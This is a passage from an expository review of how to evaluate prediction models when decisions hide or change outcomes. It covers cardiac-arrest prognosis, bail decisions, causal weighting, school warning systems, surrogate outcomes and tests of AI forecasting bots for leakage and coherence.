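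The other 1,431 died, and nobody knows what would have happened to them with full treatment. In 867 cases, doctors had withdrawn life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, but doctors may have held back some treatments that could have kept them alive. The share of all patients who had the potential for a good outcome could therefore be anywhere from 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, to 86%, if all of them could have.

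To narrow this range, 38 experts from several countries reviewed the cases by video in groups of three or four. They saw each patient's brain scans and electrical recordings and could ask for more details from the record. Each expert then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | Patients for whom at least one expert gave this estimate | Patients for whom all experts did |
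|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 | 227 |
| 5% or more | 443 | 70 |
| 10% or more | 203 | 18 |

If each of the 913 patients had a 1% chance of recovery, about 9 would have recovered, so 913 is not the number who could have been saved. Giving each patient the lowest chance in their band (1%, 5% or 10%) produces a better minimum. Among the 1,431 patients, that is about 37 recoveries using the most optimistic expert for each patient, and about 6 using the most pessimistic.

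Even 37 hidden recoveries would matter for judging a test. Adding them to the 620 patients who did recover gives 657 with the potential for a good outcome. If a test had marked all 37 as hopeless, its false-positive rate would be at least 5.6%, but all 37 predictions would appear correct in the records.

The 913 also depends on how many experts reviewed each case. Suppose each expert independently has a 25% probability of putting a patient's chance of recovery at 1% or more. At least one of three experts would do so in 58% of cases, and at least one of ten in 94%, so with a larger panel almost every death could have ended up in this group. The 227 would shrink with a larger panel, since ten people are less likely to agree than three.

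Expert judgement is useful here because experts can consider details that a simple rule would miss, and they were consistent when Elmer and colleagues showed them 34 cases again at least a year later. They also agreed that 518 of the patients had less than a 1% chance of recovery. Counting those patients as unable to recover would lower the upper limit on potential good outcomes from 86% to 64%. The remaining range is still wide, and it depends on the experts being right.

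It is much harder to check whether the experts were right. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, and the experts usually gave them more than a 50% chance of recovery. But an expert who was optimistic about everyone would also have passed this test. The experts also saw these patients' information up to discharge, which may have made the cases easy to recognize. A fuller test would also have hidden the outcomes of patients who did badly despite continued treatment.

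For the uncertain cases, the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made recovery seem less likely. As Elmer and colleagues point out, the experts had also gained their experience in hospitals where withdrawal of life support hides mistakes. An expert who has seen a hundred patients die after a certain test result may never have learned whether any could have lived. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than the others, either because they knew the cases better or because they shared the assumptions behind the original decisions.

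Expert estimates are therefore better for showing how uncertain the missing outcomes are than for replacing them. An AI model trained on the experts' average estimate would learn what experts believe about recovery, including any mistakes they share. Elmer and colleagues suggest that the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates might instead mark the ends of a credible range.

### Patients whose treatment continued

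Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, used real outcomes instead. They followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors had not withdrawn life support in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst, and 43 of the other 68 had died.

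The study looked at four unfavourable markers:

- no reflexes in the pupils and corneas
- severely abnormal electrical activity in the brain
- no response in the brain to stimulation of a nerve in the arm
- a high blood level of a protein that indicates damage to neurons

Within 14 days, 16 patients had two or more of these markers, and all 16 had a poor outcome. None of the 33 patients who did well were therefore false positives, but these numbers are small. At the upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals, the chance of a good outcome for patients with two or more markers could be as high as 21%, and the false-positive rate could be as high as 11%.

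The tests were less reliable earlier. Within seven days, 15 patients had two or more unfavourable markers, and one of them had a good outcome. That patient had no unfavourable markers left by the second week.

Goetze and colleagues excluded 39 patients because doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. This removed deaths that withdrawal caused, but also many of the patients with the worst test results. Among those tested, 48% of the excluded patients had no brain response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7% of the patients who had a poor outcome under continued treatment and none of those who recovered well. Only three patients in the main analysis lacked this response within 14 days, so the study provides very little evidence about that test.

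Goetze and colleagues argue that the excluded patients probably would not have recovered, because their markers were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued treatment. They also fitted a statistical model to the 101 patients and applied it to 30 of the excluded ones, 27 of whom had a predicted chance of a poor outcome of at least 90%. This is evidence that doctors were not withdrawing life support from patients with reassuring test results. But patients with false-positive results would also have had bad markers and a high predicted risk, so the comparison can't rule out that some of the excluded patients would have recovered with continued treatment.

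The exclusions could bias the results in either direction. Suppose 40 patients have two bad markers and 4 of them would recover with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw life support from 24 chosen at random, the chance that all 4 are among them is about one in nine, and in that case the test would appear perfect. But doctors and families might instead continue treatment for the patients who look strongest, based on signs that nobody records. The remaining 16 would then have a better chance of recovery than the whole group, and the test would look worse than it is.

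Doctors also saw the test results of the patients who stayed in the study and could still limit treatment after four weeks. The study didn't systematically record such decisions, so some of the 43 deaths may have occurred because doctors limited treatment in response to a poor prognosis.

Goetze and colleagues report that larger studies from South Korea and Italy, where doctors did not withdraw life support, also found no false positives for any recommended pair of markers. These results are more convincing because the researchers didn't have to exclude patients whose life support had been withdrawn. Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors in such places may still treat a patient less intensively if they expect a poor outcome.

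AI developers can also use data from these countries. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* uses records of Korean patients who all received continued intensive care. Such records are better for training and testing a model than records in which many deaths followed withdrawal.

The German and American studies conflict less than they may seem to, partly because they define a good outcome differently. Elmer and colleagues counted patients as having a good outcome if they left hospital alive and conscious, even if they depended on others for care. In the German study, 25 patients were alive after a year but too disabled to count as a good outcome. Some of the 16 patients with two or more bad markers could therefore have woken up without counting as false positives.

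The timing also differed. The German study's strongest result is for tests done in the second week. In the American study, doctors withdrew life support for neurological reasons a median of 76 hours after the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who woke up took more than 91 hours. Good results for tests at 14 days don't show that the same tests are safe to rely on at day three.

Doctors also withdraw life support early in clinical trials. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* reports that doctors in one large trial withdrew it, at a median of 53 hours, from 345 patients who had not had the trial's formal assessment. According to *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, doctors in the newer STEPCARE trial must not withdraw life support before 72 hours on neurological grounds alone. This rule gives more patients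 time to wake up, but withdrawal after 72 hours will still hide some outcomes.

For patients with several bad markers in the second week, the German, Korean and Italian results are better evidence than expert opinion, because researchers could see what happened to the patients. These results don't show who was right in the cases where the American experts disagreed. In many of those cases, the disagreement was over whether a patient's chance was above or below 1%.

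Researchers could test the experts themselves on Korean or Italian records. The experts would see only the first few days of each record and estimate the patient's chance of recovery, and researchers would compare the estimates with what happened. Researchers would need many patients to check the lowest estimates, because if 100 patients each had a 1% chance of recovery, there would be a 37% probability that none recovered.

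## Estimating late or missing outcomes from records

Court records are missing some outcomes, much as medical records are when doctors withdraw life support. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. If the defendant goes home, the court later learns whether they return for their hearing. If they stay in jail, guards bring them to court, so nobody learns whether they would have come on their own. The data for testing an algorithm that predicts failures to appear therefore have selective labels.

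Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those (15%) fail to appear. If all 300 jailed defendants would have appeared, the failure rate for the whole group would be 10.5%. If none would have appeared, it would be 40.5%. An evaluator might assume that the jailed defendants would have failed to appear at least as often as the released ones, but at most twice as often. That narrows the range to 15–19.5%, but nothing in the records justifies choosing "twice" over "three times". *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in these missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

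A common method is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record. But judges also see things that aren't in the file. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and a judge releases the 60 whose families came to court. If 6 of the 60 fail to appear, an algorithm trained on their outcomes will estimate a 10% risk for everyone with that file, even if the other 40 would have had a 30% risk. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the general point that a model trained this way reflects only the people an expert selected from those the expert saw.

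### Lenient and strict judges

Some judges release more people than others. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used this difference in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) to test algorithms with fewer guesses about missing outcomes, a method they called contraction.

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 180 of them fail to appear. The strict judge releases 700, and 126 fail to appear. The algorithm then selects the 200 defendants it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 900 releases. If 90 of those 200 failed to appear, jailing all 200 would have left 700 people free and 90 failures to appear, compared with the strict judge's 126. The evaluator doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 900.

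Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this idea to arrests in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Their simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures. Contraction alone could not produce these figures, because the algorithm would also release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated how those people would have behaved from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, then checked how the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

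Contraction works only if the judges have similar cases. If the lenient judge mostly handled shoplifting, the 90 failures would be weak evidence about the strict judge's defendants. Release also has to mean the same thing in both courtrooms, which it doesn't if only one judge orders electronic monitoring.

Even with random assignment, the method tests only a combination of the lenient judge and the algorithm. The lenient judge jailed 100 people, and we cannot know whether the algorithm would have been right to release any of them. Every judge may jail some defendants. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. The strict judge may also have been trying to prevent violence, in which case counting missed hearings is an unfair test of that judge's decisions.

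D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the underlying difficulty is that a new system must be evaluated with data from the system it is meant to improve. He welcomes newer statistical methods that give the existing rules of thumb a firmer basis.

### Weighting the untreated

Hospitals rarely assign patients to doctors at random, so evaluators there usually have to adjust for the reasons behind each treatment. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, start by defining the risk they want to predict:

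Rᵃ(τ | X) = P(Tᵃ < τ | X).

X stands for the patient's features, a for a treatment plan such as "never start the drug", and Tᵃ for the time when the event would happen under that plan. The formula gives the probability that a patient with features X would have the event before time τ if they followed the plan. To test a model of this risk, an evaluator has to estimate how well its predictions would have matched the outcomes if every patient in the records had followed the plan.

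Comparing predictions with outcomes among the patients who did follow it can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model that uses only age and sex predicts a 25% risk without treatment for each of 2,000 patients, which is correct on average. Doctors also look at a blood test that the model ignores. They treat 800 of the 1,000 patients with a bad result and 100 of the 1,000 with a good one.

| Blood test and treatment | Patients | Events | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted events |
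|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad result, untreated | 200 | 80 | 5 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Good result, untreated | 900 | 90 | 1.11 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Bad result, treated | 800 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good result, treated | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the 1,100 untreated patients there were 170 events, or 15.5%. This rate makes the model seem to overstate risk because most patients with a bad result are missing from the untreated group. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by weighting each untreated patient by 1 divided by the chance that a patient like them went untreated. Only one in five patients with a bad result went untreated, so each one who did counts as five people. The weighted total is 500 events among 2,000 patients, or 25%, as the model predicted.

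The same weights correct the other scores. The model's Brier score is 0.14 among the untreated patients but 0.19 after weighting, so the uncorrected comparison made the Brier score look better, although it made calibration look worse. For the AUC, each pair of patients is weighted by the product of their individual weights.

Patients who are untreated today may start treatment next year. Keogh and van Geloven follow each patient only until the patient departs from the plan, and recalculate the weights at each visit. A patient who stayed untreated at both of the first two visits, with an 80% chance of doing so at the first and a 50% chance at the second, gets a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that made predictions of this kind, none of which tested how well the predictions performed.

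### When the weights are wrong

Weighting depends on two of the assumptions that any use of ordinary records requires. The records must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and they must include untreated patients of every kind. If the blood test results were missing from the database, the evaluator would see only that 1,100 of 2,000 patients went untreated. All 1,100 would get the same weight, and the estimated risk would again be 15.5%, so the model would seem to overstate risk by about 60%.

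Suppose instead that the database includes the test results, but doctors treat 995 of the 1,000 patients with a bad result, so each of the other 5 counts as 200 people. On average, 2 of those 5 have the event, which gives the correct estimate of 25% for all 2,000 patients. But one event more or less changes that estimate by 10 percentage points, and there is an 8% chance that none of the 5 has the event, which would make the estimate 5%.

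Evaluators can see this problem in the data and can sometimes avoid it by leaving such patients out. Van Geloven and colleagues advise developers to define their target population as the patients who could receive any of the treatments and for whom a decision is needed. If every patient with a bad result gets the drug anyway, doctors don't need a prediction for those patients. An unrecorded cause is harder to deal with, because evaluators can calculate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion, but not whether it exists.

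Both assumptions can fail in the same study. In the example in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), the data didn't support the assumption that every kind of patient had some chance of following the treatment plan throughout, or the assumption that the records explained who received treatment, in a group that included people already taking it at the start. The researchers instead tested their predictions mainly by assuming that their estimates of the treatment's effect were correct. They acknowledge that this is circular, since a wrong estimate would distort both the predictions and the test.

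### Three causal blind spots

Many developers don't attempt any of this. Van Geloven and colleagues describe three simpler ways of handling treatment, each with what they call causal blind spots.

One method is to include the treatment as a predictor and then change its value, as with the New Zealand model whose predictions seemed to imply that a woman should stop her blood-pressure medication. That happened because the people taking medication were sicker to begin with, but the method can fail for other reasons too. Several models built on data from heart patients predicted a lower risk of death for obese patients than for the others. Obesity can cause heart disease, so patients who developed the disease without being obese were more likely to have some other cause, perhaps a dangerous gene, which gaining weight would not remove.

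A British study of more than 17 million adults seemed to show that smokers were less likely to die of COVID-19. Its model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, and attributed part of the harm from smoking to them. The researchers had warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but it nearly led France to leave smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

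Another approach is to use only patients who received the treatment, or only those who didn't. A review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs, found that all 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it. Doctors presumably had reasons for choosing those patients, and the models' predictions may be wrong for patients they would have turned down.

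Excluding people who later start treatment adds another error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 untreated people have a heart attack within five years, and half of the other 900 start taking statins in that time. A developer who keeps only those who never took statins has 550 people and 100 heart attacks, so the five-year risk looks like 18% instead of 10%. People who had an early heart attack stay in the data because they had no time to start the drug first. Keogh and van Geloven's method avoids this by keeping people in the data until the day they start treatment.

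The third approach is to ignore treatment, as QRISK3 does with later statin prescriptions. This makes low risk estimates falsely reassuring and high ones hard to act on. A high risk under current care doesn't show that more aggressive treatment would help, because the model contains no information about how the patient would do under it.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

The regression discontinuity design described earlier can also measure the effect of a warning label. If a school system labels students as high-risk when their predicted chance of graduating is below 75.5%, an evaluator can compare students just below and just above that cutoff to estimate

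E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | score = cutoff],

where Y(high) is a student's outcome with the high-risk label and Y(moderate) is the same student's outcome with the label below it. The evaluator fits one line to the graduation rates just below the cutoff and another to those just above. The gap between the lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect of the label.

The method assumes that, under either label, the expected outcome would change smoothly with the score. This assumption fails if something else changes at the same cutoff, such as eligibility for a free summer school. The evaluator also has to choose how far from the cutoff to include students. Doubling the distance roughly doubles the number of students and cuts the random error by about 30%, but it can quadruple the bias from fitting a straight line to a curve.

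*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used this design to study a warning system that Wisconsin introduced in 2012. Each year the system used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores and family income, to predict whether the student would finish high school on time. School counsellors mostly used the predictions made in eighth grade, about five years before graduation, so schools had been acting on the predictions for years by the time the outcomes were known.

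The system ranked students fairly well. Among about 215,000 students, nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The AUC was 0.80, below the 0.86 in an earlier study of the system.

The scores were poorly calibrated, consistently understating students' chances of graduating. Help that schools gave in response to the warnings could explain part of the gap, but not most of it. Among White students with a score of about 35%, around 80% graduated, a difference of about 45 percentage points, while the study's highest plausible estimate for the effect of the high-risk label is 12 points.

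Perdomo and colleagues call the poor calibration benign because students with higher scores still graduated more often. That pattern holds within each group, but not when schools rank everyone together. Non-White students with an 80% graduation rate had scores of about 60%, and White students with the same graduation rate had lower scores. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have helped White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out.

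To estimate the effect of the labels, the researchers compared students within one percentage point of each cutoff, in districts that used the system.

| Change of label | Students | Change in on-time graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the result is compatible with no effect or a small harmful one. A study would need about four times as many students near the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Even so, the estimate is much more informative than the raw graduation rates, which would imply that moving a student from moderate to high risk lowers their chance of graduating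 by at least 13 points.

The estimate applies only to students near the cutoff. It also measures the effect of the label rather than of the whole system, since schools could see scores for students on both sides. If the label had little effect, it would be hard to find out why because, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores.

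Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether schools needed individual predictions. They built one model from all the available data and another from facts about schools and districts only. Of the 11% of students whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the simpler model. If extra help raised a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points in either group, the state would gain about 360 graduates a year with either model. The full model's better accuracy would matter only if help worked better for the students it identified, or if it found struggling students in good schools whom the simpler model would miss.

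### Early measurements in place of late ones

Randomized trials of school warning systems have reported results before the students graduated. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no change in suspensions or low grades. The drop in absence is evidence that the system raises graduation rates only if better attendance leads to more graduations.

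The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for this in 1989. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the late outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and once S is known, Z must give no further information about Y:

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

Suppose 95% of students with good attendance graduate, compared with 60% of the others, and a programme raises the share with good attendance from 70% to 80%. If the criterion holds, the graduation rate rises from 84.5% to 88%. But suppose the programme only sends a bus to collect students who would otherwise stay at home, and they learn nothing more when they arrive. These students still have a 60% chance of graduating, so the overall rate stays at 84.5%. Among students with good attendance, the graduation rate is 91% with the programme and 95% without it, which violates the criterion. The surrogate was meant to avoid waiting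 until the students reach graduation age, but nobody can check for this violation before then.

A trial of heart drugs showed that the assumption can be dangerous. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack indicate a higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomized only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients who received these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. The drugs would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats. Using cancer stage as a surrogate for death raises the same concern.

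Several early measurements can work better than one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, use older records to predict the late outcome from a set of early ones. They then calculate this prediction for everyone in a new trial and compare the averages of the two groups:

effect = E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | control], where μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X] in the older records.

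Here X is what was known about each person before the trial. In the bus example, an index that included grades as well as attendance would have forecast a smaller gain, because the students' grades had not improved.

In a Californian job-training experiment, the method would have given a good estimate of the programme's effect on employment over nine years, using employment data from only the first year and a half. The standard error would have been 35% smaller than that of an estimate from the nine-year outcomes.

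The index still works only if the early measurements together meet Prentice's condition, and if early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the trial as in the older records. Suppose that, in the older records, people with a job after 18 months went on to work 60% of the time, and people without one 30%. A new programme sends participants to college, which lowers the share with a job at 18 months from 50% to 30%. The index then forecasts that the programme will reduce the share of time they work in the long run by 6 percentage points, even if their degrees later get them better and steadier jobs. Hotz, Imbens and Klerman found a real case of this problem when they reanalysed the Californian experiment in 2006. Programmes that pushed people to find work quickly had an early advantage over education and training, but it didn't last.

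An AI system can also break the relationship between early and late outcomes. If schools know that absences trigger a warning, some may record absences less strictly, and attendance will improve in the data without any change in who graduates.

### Varying predictions on purpose

Weighting requires assumptions about why people received a treatment, and surrogates require assumptions about what an early result means for the later outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning predictions at random, which removes the need to explain who got which prediction. Without random assignment, comparing people who got different predictions would not show whether the predictions had any effect, because a useful model gives different predictions to people who were already different.

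Let α₀ and α₁ be the event rates after a prediction of "no event" and a prediction of "event". The number of people needed in each group is about

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator of the sample-size formula. Below some effect size, investigators cannot assemble a large enough group to detect the effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call such cases regions of indistinguishability.

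They tried the method on data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but there was no evidence of an effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny and clicks were rare, so they detected it in only about half of the random samples of 100,000.

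The test can also miss large effects that cancel out. If a warning makes half of the patients safer and harms the other half equally, the average doesn't change. The test doesn't shorten the wait for a late outcome either. If Wisconsin had given eighth-graders random scores, it would still have taken five years to see who graduated.

A random label could harm a patient much more than a shirt on the wrong side of the page harms a shopper. Suppose a hospital randomly labels high-risk patients "high risk" or "low risk", and doctors treat only those labeled "high risk". With groups of 40, enough to detect a fall in the event rate from 40% to 20%, the false "low risk" labels would cause about 8 events. With the groups of 4,600 needed to detect a fall to 38%, they would cause about 90. Detecting the weaker effect causes more harm because the number of patients needed grows faster than the harm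 to each one shrinks. Raising the chance of detecting the effect from about half to 80% would double both the group sizes and the harm.

A hospital can reduce this harm by randomizing whether doctors see the real prediction. Some patients would still go without a useful warning, but no doctor would receive a false one. The hospital could also randomize only the alert threshold, for example between 28% and 32%. This would affect only patients whose predicted risk falls in that range, and the right decision for them was probably already unclear.

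## Testing AI forecasters of public events

Researchers can't repeat an election the way a hospital can try two alert thresholds on thousands of patients, so they mostly test AI forecasters of public events by asking questions and waiting for the outcomes. The newest results come from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI systems (bots) and compares them with professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question.

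When the answer to a question turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the professionals gave 60% to what happened, a score of −0.26 means the bots gave it 59.8%. The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to 49%.

The professionals' lead is much too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the two teams may still differ. Four of the ten professionals did better than every bot.

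The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result from July 2026. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Some of its questions come with the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, so a system can score well by repeating the price. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, adds that sports databases or climate records can settle some of the questions, whereas the company's clients ask about new situations with little data.

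### What a good score leaves untested

Metaculus prevents this kind of copying by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but its questions have short horizons. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the spring 2026 questions were about events from January to May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The answer was no for 67% of the yes-or-no questions. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a three-month forecast, but a bot that does well by following it may do badly on ten-year forecasts.

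Average scores are also a weak measure of skill at predicting rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% for all the others gets a Brier score of 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows only the 5% base rate of the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better score of about 0.10.

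For still rarer events, luck can reverse the ranking. If 100 independent disasters each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none occurs. A forecaster who gave each 0.1% would then score better than one who correctly gave 1%.

Calibration has a different weakness, which is that a less useful forecast can be better calibrated. Before a papal election with 100 candidates, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving each a 1% chance. Paleka and colleagues compare this with a forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is more useful but less well calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won rather than one in ten. It does have the better (lower) Brier score, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

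A forecaster can also top a leaderboard by gambling. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins (lower is better). Two gamblers who predict opposite results with complete confidence will score 0 and 1, so one of them always beats the honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, because a gambler is unlikely to keep winning.

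The tournaments don't test whether a bot can predict the effects of a decision, such as whether a government could avert a strike by settling with the union. Metaculus hid the forecasts while questions were open, as in a silent trial, so the forecasts could not easily change events.

### Hiding the outcomes of past events

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking an AI system about past events and hiding everything written after a chosen date. They call this backtesting or pastcasting. It measures forecasting skill only if the system can't learn the answer in some other way.

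An AI can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from the fact that it was included in a test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and researchers used that question in a test in 2025. To score the AI's prediction, they must already have known the answer. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer could only be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set, and at least 10% in another, required no forecasting for reasons like this.

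Questions that researchers write from later news reports have a similar problem. One question was whether a body would turn up in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that it happened. Even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on questions from the same data set.

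Search engines leak answers too. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages relevant to 393 past questions and limited Google's results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. One 2016 article about North Korean missiles linked to news of a launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which implied that none had happened.

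El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that strongly leaked the answer. The gap probably exaggerates how much leaks distort an ordinary test, because searches had found the answer to all 93 questions, and the model read only the leaky pages, without the 70 or so clean ones that the searches also returned.

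The model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for their models, but some models contain information about later events. Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't work well either. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to answer as if they lacked some information.

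The review also describes a 2024 system that slightly outperformed the human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.093 against the crowd's 0.095. The result did not hold up on other questions. In live forecasting in the third quarter of 2024, the best bots trailed the professionals by 11 points, though professionals are stronger opponents than a crowd.

A safer approach is to save web pages when the question is asked and let the system search only those. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026) for 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 10,100 pages for each. Their test can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, but it became unreliable for newer models within months. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of events after October.

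Even a test without leaks can't easily cover long horizons. The outcomes in this test came by December 2025, about two months after the questions. To test a ten-year forecast today, researchers would need a model trained only on text from 2016 or earlier, and its accuracy would be weak evidence about the models people use now.

### Checking whether probabilities fit together

Evaluators can also test a forecaster before the outcome is known by comparing its answers with each other. If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and gives "someone else wins" 70%, at least one answer is wrong. Lowering both by 10 points, to 40% and 60%, improves the average Brier score of the two by 0.01 whoever wins.

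Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure such inconsistencies by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by treating the model's probabilities as prices. For events i with stated probabilities pᵢ, the profit is

max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here bᵢ is the stake on event i, negative for a bet against it, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i occurs in possible outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, this worst-case profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, meaning that they could all come from one probability distribution.

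In one example, a model gave 40% to a small fall in a share price, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The first two add up to 78.33%, so the third is 3.34 percentage points too high. At the model's odds, a bettor who buys bets paying a third of a dollar on each of the first two outcomes and sells a bet with the same payout on the third gains about 1.1 cents whatever the share does.

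Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures gave similar rankings of the models (rank correlation 0.91). Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant details in the question could make a model's answers about ten times as incoherent.

Consistency checks are useful for long-range forecasts because they don't need an outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues published 3,000 of them for questions that resolve in 2028 in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They also tested ten consistency rules on questions with known answers, to see which rules indicated accuracy. The best indicator was the rule that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both. Breaking this rule correlated with the Brier score, where higher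 is worse, at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the models that broke it more tended to be slightly more accurate.

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent without any foresight. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% would never lose to a bettor who only exploits inconsistent forecasts. A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the rules. The correlation between coherence and accuracy may arise because better models do better on both, in which case training a model to be coherent might not make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to fit some of the rules, its accuracy did not reliably improve. *Logically Consistent Accurate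 Forecasts* (2026) aims only to make related forecasts consistent without making them less accurate.

### Forecasting a simulated world

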